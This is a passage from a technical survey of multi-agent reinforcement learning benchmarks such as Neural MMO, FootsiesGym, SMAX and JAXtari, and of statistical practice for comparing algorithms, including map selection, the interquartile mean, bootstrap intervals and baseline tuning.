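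The agents in these experiments were far from finishing the game. After five billion steps with MAPPO, fewer than 2% of episodes reached the third floor, and the last four billion steps had added only 2% of the maximum reward. Most agents died of hunger or thirst. Adding a small immediate reward for gaining food and water, and a penalty for losing them, raised the return noticeably, which suggests the agents had trouble linking a death to not eating many steps earlier. The results are a year old, and newer methods may do better.

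Neural MMO, an open-source project modelled on online role-playing games, puts far more agents into one world. They look for food and water, fight, improve their skills and trade in a shared market. In the first experiments, described in *Neural MMO* (2019), agents trained in larger populations always performed better, and explored more because they spread out to avoid competition. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) gives a capacity of more than 1,000 agents, but researchers usually run 128.

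A 2023 contest tested whether agents could cope with new tasks, maps and opponents. Each agent received a task at the start of an episode, such as travelling to a certain place or acquiring an item. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,297 training tasks and 63 harder test tasks, with little overlap between them. In the first round, each entry controlled all 128 agents in its world, and the best entry completed 17% of its tasks. In the final, nine entries shared each world, with 14 agents each, on 256 maps that none had seen. The best entry from the first round completed 25% of its tasks in the final, and the organisers' baseline completed 6%.

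The winning entry probably did better in the final because most of its neighbours were weaker than copies of itself. The organisers note that the first round can therefore underrate a strong policy. The winning team found that success varied a lot between maps, so it trained on 1,280 of them.

Neural MMO has become faster as its worlds have grown. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) reports about 3,000 agent steps a second on one processor core. Suárez, who leads the project, trained agents in the third version for 640 billion steps in 80 hours on six graphics processors, or about 2.2 million steps a second. One core running the second version would need almost seven years to simulate that many steps.

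### FootsiesGym: a fighting game with one problem left in

FootsiesGym, by McDonald and colleagues, shows what a designer can learn by simplifying a game. It runs *Footsies*, a free fighting game that HiFight released in 2018. Two fighters move back and forth, attack and block. There is no health bar, and a player hit by a special attack loses the round. A player can block three attacks, and the next one breaks the guard and leaves an opening.

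McDonald and colleagues chose *Footsies* because it leaves out combos, the long chains of blows in most commercial fighting games. A combo tests whether a player can carry out a known sequence once the first blow has landed. *Footsies* isolates the part of a fight before that, when both players are looking for an opening and every choice has a counter, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The delay before the game carries out an action determines which attacks an agent has to predict. An agent can block an attack on sight only if this delay, plus a wait of up to four frames until its next choice, fits within the frames before the blow lands. The following results for three settings are based on McDonald and colleagues' frame counts.

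| Attack | Frames before it can hit | Blocked on sight, no delay | Delay of 8 frames | Delay of 12 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standing | 4 | Always possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Ordinary, with a direction | 3 | Sometimes | Impossible | Impossible |
| Special, standing | 11 | Always possible | Sometimes | Impossible |
| Special, with a direction | 2 | Sometimes | Impossible | Impossible |

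Agents trained with no delay were purely reactive. They beat a random opponent more often than agents trained with a 12-frame delay, but did very badly against a motionless one because they seldom started a fight. The agents trained with the 12-frame delay beat the motionless opponent almost every time. With the default delay of eight frames, agents have to predict most attacks rather than react to them.

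The program runs up to 52,500 steps a second on a workstation with 24 cores, when four copies of it each play 128 games at once. The 25 million steps of one training run therefore take about eight minutes to simulate, not counting the time for learning. This made it practical to train four methods five times each:

- PPO with a constant bonus for random choices;
- PPO with a bonus that shrinks to zero during training;
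- EMAgnet, which pulls the policy towards a running average of its own past versions;
- prioritised fictitious self-play, or PFSP, in which one game in five is against a saved earlier version, usually one that the agent tends to lose to.

McDonald and colleagues compared the methods in direct matches and then trained three challengers against each frozen agent to estimate its exploitability. EMAgnet beat both forms of PPO in the direct matches, but the challengers did best against EMAgnet, a weakness that direct matches alone would not have revealed. PFSP beat every other method, although its estimated exploitability was not significantly lower than PPO's.

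The evidence for that weakness is thin. The only statistically significant difference was between EMAgnet and PFSP, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap between EMAgnet and PPO could be due to chance, and the researchers had not tuned any of the methods carefully. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the result, though, since all three researchers had helped to develop EMAgnet.

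No method reliably learned the directional special attack, which requires holding a button for so long that random play almost never produces it. One PPO variant used the move for a while and then stopped. The agents could win without it, because pressing attack again during an ordinary attack triggers the standing special attack.

Bonuses for random choices help in small card games but may make the long hold even harder to learn. McDonald and colleagues also offer a version with extra actions that start and release the charge. Agents in that version used the move much more and did about as well against a random opponent. Researchers can therefore study strategy with or without the exploration problem.

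### What the designer's theory leaves out

Agents that do well in *Footsies* may still be poor at fighting games with combos. McDonald and colleagues concede that the game is much simpler than modern commercial ones. Any environment built to test one thing will omit whatever its author considers unimportant, and some of what is omitted may matter.

The Neural MMO contest scored each agent by its own tasks, so helping others earned nothing. Both winning teams disabled giving away items and gold, actions that would matter in a test of cooperation. The tasks covered combat, exploration, trade and more, but across 86 entries the ranking by tasks completed correlated at 0.91 with the ranking by average lifespan. Much of the score probably measured survival, though this may be because agents must survive to do anything else.

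Suárez and colleagues had a related problem with earlier versions, which rewarded survival directly. They thought such a broad goal always favours a few dominant strategies, and even the best entries had not learned to use all of the game's systems. This was one reason they introduced separate tasks.

Craftax-Coop has the opposite problem. Its designers built it to require cooperation, but the return doesn't closely reflect how much agents cooperate. MAPPO's agents traded most and made the most stone swords, which require a trade, yet had the lowest return of the three algorithms. Al Omari and colleagues see the success of independent learners as a sign that popular multi-agent methods suit only a few familiar environments. That conclusion is premature, because each algorithm had only three training runs and the final returns were similar.

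### How faithful is a fast copy?

Rewriting an existing game for speed may also change how hard it is. SMAX leaves out the shields and slow healing of some *StarCraft* units, and three unit types with special mechanics. It also replaces SMAC's simple enemy with one whose units look for opponents using only what they can see themselves.

Rutherford and colleagues argue that a team could always win half its battles by copying the enemy's program, so a win rate below 50% is a failure to learn. This holds if the armies are identical, but several of SMAX's maps give the enemy more units, such as six marines against five. A team that plays as well as the enemy should lose more than half of those battles.

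Researchers have checked their copies in several ways:

| Copy | Check against the original or known values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MPE in JaxMARL | Compare every observation and reward in 1,000 random games | Same to within 0.0001 |
| Hanabi in JaxMARL | Replay 10,000 games of trained agents | Same states and scores |
| Overcooked in JaxMARL | Train in the copy, test in both | Similar scores |
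| Small poker games in BluffJAX | Compare the exploitability of random play with published values | Same values |
| SMAX | Compare training results with SMAC | Some similarity, with different rules |

Replaying trained agents' games is a stronger test than random play, which rarely reaches important late-game situations. SMAX reuses SMAC's map names but is best understood as a different game, so the two sets of win rates aren't directly comparable.

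### Solved in seconds

Small games are quick to train on, but agents may soon master them. Suarez reports that agents trained with the latest version of his library learn its copy of *Pong* in three to five seconds and most of its other games in one to ten minutes. Such games are useful for catching programming errors but can hardly distinguish good algorithms from excellent ones.

Designers can respond by publishing several difficulty levels. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) does this for single agents that must stay within safety limits. In one task, a robot spider has to keep one more leg off the ground at each successive level. Most existing methods can learn something useful at the lowest of the three levels, and the highest leaves plenty of room for improvement. Multiplayer designers can also raise the difficulty through the number of players or the amount of hidden information.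 *BluffJAX* ranges from Kuhn poker, which researchers have solved exactly, to full Texas hold'em.

Publishing the map generator and its code also delays saturation, because testers can make new maps whenever agents have learned the old ones. Choe and colleagues released everything from the contest, including the trained agents, so later researchers can test new agents against the contest's winners.

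### One more suite

Each new suite also divides researchers' attention. Rutherford and colleagues cite a survey of 75 papers on multi-agent learning, half of which used only one environment and another 30% only two. If those papers use different environments, readers can't directly compare their algorithms. The *StarCraft* battles alone now exist as SMAC, SMACv2, SMAC-Hard, MessySMAC, SMAClite and SMAX.

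Reddi and colleagues compare 11 multi-agent suites in a table that includes their own. *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX* (2026) introduces a training library that connects to 20 suites of all kinds, but lists only three under multi-agent and hidden-information games. Such libraries make testing on several suites less work, as do common interfaces. Craftax-Coop follows JaxMARL's interface, and both Neural MMO 2.0 and FootsiesGym follow PettingZoo's.

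Researchers with a common interface still have to choose games, so Rutherford and colleagues also recommend a minimum set for each kind of research. For cooperation with unfamiliar partners, they list two-player Hanabi and the five original Overcooked kitchens. Gessler and colleagues later found no meaningful gap between self-play and cross-play scores in two of those kitchens. A recommended set needs revision when evidence like this appears, or researchers will keep using weak tests.

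### Between old games and new ones

Some projects combine the advantages of old games and research environments. FootsiesGym, for example, uses *Footsies*, a game that an outsider designed for people to play. McDonald and colleagues kept the original game code and added the observations, rewards and parallel play. They avoided both rewriting the rules and the copyright problem with ROMs. The game can also run in a web browser, which would make it easier to test agents against people. However, it is hard to find a free game that happens to isolate the right problem.

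Rebuilding a retro game as a fast simulator keeps a well-known design but gives up exact equivalence to the original. Delfosse and colleagues chose not to reproduce the Atari console's hardware timing in JAXtari because doing so would slow down a graphics processor and make the rules hard to edit. They aimed instead for games as hard to learn as the originals. PPO's learning curves were similar in the two versions of 15 games, and agents found the same shortcuts in both versions of *Kangaroo*. Final scores were of the same order of magnitude, though one could still be several times the other. Agents trained in one version can't be expected to transfer directly to the other, and JAXtari drops the cartridges' built-in game modes.

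*JAXenstein* (2026) borrows less, using the rendering method of the 1992 shooter *Wolfenstein 3D* in a new first-person benchmark that so far has no computer-controlled characters. Researchers can also call an unmodified emulator from a compiled training program, as the library with 20 suites does for Atari, Game Boy and Nintendo games. This preserves the original rules, but the emulator still limits speed.

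Of these compromises, only FootsiesGym is built for two learning players. If someone adds a second player to JAXtari's *Pong*, researchers could check it against the multiplayer emulator by recording games between trained agents in the emulator, replaying the same joystick moves in JAXtari, and looking for the first frame where the two versions differ.

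## When can a comparison between algorithms be trusted?

Even if designers check every game in a suite, they may leave each laboratory to choose which games to run, how long to train, how many times to repeat the training and how to average the results. Any of these choices can change which algorithm wins, so a suite should include rules for testing as well as games.

### What researchers published

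Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) surveyed 75 conference papers on cooperative learning, accepted between 2016 and 2022, in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. They found that papers commonly relied on a single suite, that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and that many didn't report how often they tested the agents during training or over how many episodes. About 40% of the 2021 papers had no ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a new method to find out which part produces the gain.

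Papers also reported very different win rates for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in the survey, on the same SMAC maps. On the map MMM2, differences in game version and training length explained some of the spread, but papers that matched on both, and on every other reported detail, still got different results. Unreported settings probably explain some of the remaining spread, and chance probably explains some too, because most researchers trained each algorithm only a few times.

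### Three maps that decide a ranking

SMAC has 23 maps and no agreed set that every paper must use, so researchers can run many of them and publish only the results that favour their method. Gorsane and colleagues showed that the choice of maps can change the result by reanalysing the original SMAC experiments, which cover 14 maps with five training runs per algorithm. Over all 14, QMIX beat VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' value estimates. On a typical selection of six, with two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

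The win rates in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* show where QMIX's lead came from. The table averages them over different groups of maps.

| Maps | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 53.4% | 65.3% |
| The six in the reanalysis | 59.2% | 57.7% |
| 2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2 | 7.3% | 58.7% |
| The other 11 | 66.0% | 67.1% |

Nearly all of QMIX's lead over VDN comes from three maps, none of which is among the six. QMIX may well be better at that kind of battle, but the results then support "QMIX beats VDN" only for those three maps.

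Castro found the same dependence in single-player Atari when he compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of the games, using five training runs per game. The ranking could change dramatically with the subset. Error bars don't reflect this, because they estimate how much results would vary if training were repeated on the same games.

Gorsane and colleagues therefore want designers to name a compulsory minimum set of tasks, with exact settings. Since their survey, researchers have continued to choose their own maps. In *AIR*, Zhou, Zhang and Fan (2024) tested a new exploration method on six hard or very hard SMAC maps, and it did best on five. Choosing hard maps is defensible, since the best algorithms had already mastered most of the popular ones. But readers cannot tell whether researchers chose their maps before or after seeing the results, and a compulsory set would remove that doubt.

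### The protocol, step by step

Gorsane and colleagues propose the following defaults for cooperative games:

1. Use more than one suite. Compare the new method with the strongest published method of its kind, and tune all the baselines with the same compute budget.
2. Train each algorithm ten times on every task. Off-policy algorithms such as QMIX, which store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, get 2 million steps. On-policy algorithms such as MAPPO, which learn only from fresh steps, get 20 million.
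3. Every 10,000 steps, test the agents for 32 episodes. Record the return and any measure specific to the game, such as the win rate, and report the average with a 95% confidence interval.
4. Take the best joint policy found during training and test it for 320 new episodes.
5. Rescale the returns on each task so that the lowest return of any algorithm becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
6. Put the rescaled scores in a table with a row for each run and a column for each task, and summarise it with the interquartile mean and the other statistics described below.
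7. Publish all settings, the computing power used, the code and the raw results.

The fourth step matters because 2 million steps include 200 tests, and the best of 200 results is partly luck. Testing the policy again removes most of that luck. The score still describes the agents at their peak, however, so a collapse later in training doesn't lower it.

The choice between reporting peak scores and scores at the end of training can affect a comparison more than the difference between the algorithms does. An Atari method called CURL appeared to beat an older method, DER, but CURL's published results used a peak score. When Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) scored DER the same way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, DER came out far ahead.

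Rescaling, the fifth step, can make weak agents look strong, as a similar scale did in Melting Pot. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports that 11 algorithms scored between 6.5 and 11.1 in the cooperative mode of *Entombed*, and concludes that none found an effective policy. Rescaling would still give the best of them a perfect score of 1.

Gorsane and colleagues limit the protocol to cooperative games. In a competitive game, the return depends on the opponent, so testers need to measure Elo ratings or exploitability, and they still need repeated training runs.

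### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Suppose two algorithms play four games, with two training runs per game. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level.

| Game | Algorithm A, two runs | Algorithm B, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.9, 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.7 | 1.0, 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.0, 7.0 | 1.2, 1.5 |
| **Mean** | **1.91** | **1.05** |
| **Interquartile mean** | **0.60** | **1.00** |

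A ranks first by the mean because of one game. To get the interquartile mean, we sort an algorithm's eight scores, drop the lowest two and the highest two, and average the rest. For A this leaves 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, so B now ranks first. Agarwal and colleagues note such outliers in the Atari game *James Bond*, where two algorithms scored more than 50 times human level.

Many Atari papers used the median instead, which also resists outliers but ignores more of the data. An algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The median also needs more runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. With the median, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement, far more than with the interquartile mean.

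They recommend a stratified bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. In the example, it works like this:

1. For each game, draw two scores at random from that algorithm's two runs, allowing the same score to come up twice.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of the eight scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, then discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

The remaining results form a 95% interval, which runs from 0.55 to 0.65 for A and from 0.95 to 1.05 for B. These intervals are too narrow, because the procedure can only reuse scores it already has, and a third run might have scored 0.2. Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game and too narrow with three.

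Some tasks need more runs than others. Tomilin and colleagues trained their single-agent methods 20 times in eight environments and checked what they would have concluded from fewer runs. With three runs, they could not tell which method was best. Their measure of the confidence interval's width fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten runs, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks but still 30% on the hardest.

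The protocol also includes three other statistics, because the interquartile mean hides both triumphs and disasters:

- The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 1, it is 0.34 for A and 0.05 for B.
- The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen game. B beats A with a probability of 75%, since it always wins in three of the four games.
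- A performance profile plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the second of these to published claims on Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated single-player games. In several cases, the method claimed to be better had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the other, where 50% means that neither is more likely to win.

In a suite that mixes kinds of game, the interquartile mean can hide how badly an algorithm does at one kind. It drops the lowest quarter of the scores, which amounts to six of the 24 games in the multiplayer Atari suite, and only five of those 24 are mixed-sum or cooperative. If an algorithm did worst in those five, its interquartile mean would be the same whether it played them poorly or failed at them completely.

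### Strong and weak baselines

A new method also looks better if the older ones have had less tuning. Castro gives the example of SimPLe, an Atari method whose creators reported that it beat Rainbow after a short period of training. Other researchers later showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

In cooperative learning, the natural baseline is a set of independent learners. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared three independent learners with six methods that use information from the whole team during training. In each suite, they tuned every algorithm on one task, running each combination of settings three times, and used the best settings on the other tasks. The table gives the best average return from each group on four of the 25 tasks.

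| Task | Best independent learner | Best method with team information |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 4 agents and 3 food items | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SMAC, 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 21.15 | 19.03 |
| SMAC, MMM2 | 13.69 | 18.49 |
| Warehouse robots, 4 agents | 31.82 | 49.42 |

Independent learners kept up in the first two tasks but fell well behind in the others, where agents see little and have to coordinate closely. The algorithms are now dated, but the results show that a paper can't establish that its method benefits from team information unless it compares the method with a tuned independent learner.

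Newer studies also find that elaborate methods often lose to standard ones. *An Extended Benchmarking* (2025) tested 11 algorithms on cooperative tasks outside SMAC. Three methods with special exploration techniques, which had done very well on SMAC or in simulated football, mostly lost to standard methods such as MAPPO. This is good evidence that success on SMAC doesn't automatically carry over, but weaker evidence about what the newer methods can do, because they ran with settings their creators had recommended for other tasks. The paper justifies this with preliminary tests in which tuning made no significant difference.

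"Independent learning" covers algorithms of very different quality. In one group of mixed-sum environments in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), independent SAC averaged about 65,400 points and QMIX about 68,400, while IPPO, which is also independent, averaged 13,500, less than the random player's 17,600. The standard deviations were as high as 45,000, so the order near the top means little, but almost any new method would have looked good if IPPO had been the only simple baseline.

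### Steps, hours and electricity

The protocol gives on-policy algorithms ten times as many steps as off-policy ones, following Papoudakis and colleagues. They argue that on-policy algorithms need more steps but usually no more time, provided the simulator is fast. *An Extended Benchmarking* instead gives every algorithm the same number of steps. On its foraging tasks, QMIX took eight hours on average and MAPPO two. On the games with image observations, QMIX took 40 hours and MAPPO 82. Algorithms given equal steps can therefore use different amounts of computing time, and either rule favors some algorithms over others.

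The choice could explain some of the results from 2020, when the on-policy learners had ten times QMIX's budget. On the foraging task in the table, the independent learner IA2C scored 0.99 and QMIX 0.15. But the 2025 study suggests that the larger budget was not the main cause. When both algorithms had the same number of steps on a larger foraging task, MAA2C, a version of IA2C that uses team information, scored 0.71 and QMIX 0.06.

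Training time can also show that a method isn't worth the computation it requires. On the three warehouse tasks in the 2025 study, the exploration method EMC trained for an average of 19 days, about 50 times as long as MAA2C, and had a lower average return on each task.

The length of training can also change rankings, according to Castro. Atari researchers have trained for anywhere from 400,000 frames to 200 million. A final score depends on when the researchers stopped training, so a plot of scores throughout training lets readers see which algorithm leads at each point.

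Good statistics take a lot of computing time in a slow suite. Papoudakis and colleagues used 138,916 hours of processor time, or nearly 16 years on a single core, not counting tuning. Training one on-policy algorithm ten times on 14 SMAC maps, at 20 million steps a run, takes 2.8 billion steps. At the speeds Rutherford and colleagues measured for a small battle, a single copy of SMAC would need more than a year to simulate those steps, while SMAX would need about 17 minutes on a graphics processor. Designers who want researchers to do ten runs should therefore make the suite fast enough for that to be practical.

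### When the game itself changes

SMAC runs on *StarCraft II*, and Zhou and colleagues warn that results from different versions of the game are not always comparable. They used version 4.6.2 rather than 4.10, which they call simpler. *HAVEN* (2021) also uses 4.6.2, the version on which the maps' difficulty ratings are based. Some of its baseline results differ from those in earlier papers, and it gives the game version as a possible reason.

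*Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) takes a milder view, predicting that the ranking of algorithms will stay much the same in the newer version. This is a plausible expectation, not a measured result. Even if it is right, researchers can't safely copy a baseline's win rate from an old paper. If the baseline played the harder version and the new method plays the easier one, the new method gains an advantage unrelated to learning.

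Zhou and colleagues also report setting the built-in AI to its highest difficulty, but that setting had no effect in the SMAClite tests on three maps. A paper can therefore report an irrelevant setting while another omits the version, which matters. Designers can reduce the confusion by giving the suite a new version number whenever the game, a map or a default setting changes. Researchers can rerun every baseline in the version they use.

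### One score or many?

Castro recommends paying less attention to aggregate scores and analysing each game separately. An average shows that one method is ahead but not why, and the choice of games or settings can reverse the ranking. In the SMAC data, the average hides the most useful fact, that QMIX far outperforms VDN on three maps and barely differs from it on the rest. Someone who wants to improve either method would start with those three maps.

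The best argument for aggregate scores is that single-game results are noisy. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good algorithms on 26 games, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%, and the researcher can easily invent a reason why one algorithm should excel in that game. Pooling solves much of this problem, because five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, enough for a fairly narrow confidence interval around the interquartile mean.

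In a multiplayer suite, researchers should pool results only within a class of game, and only if the designers fixed the list of games beforehand. They should treat a pattern in single games as a hypothesis and test it with new training runs. If QMIX is better in battles like those on the three maps, it should also do better on new maps of the same type when trained with new random seeds.
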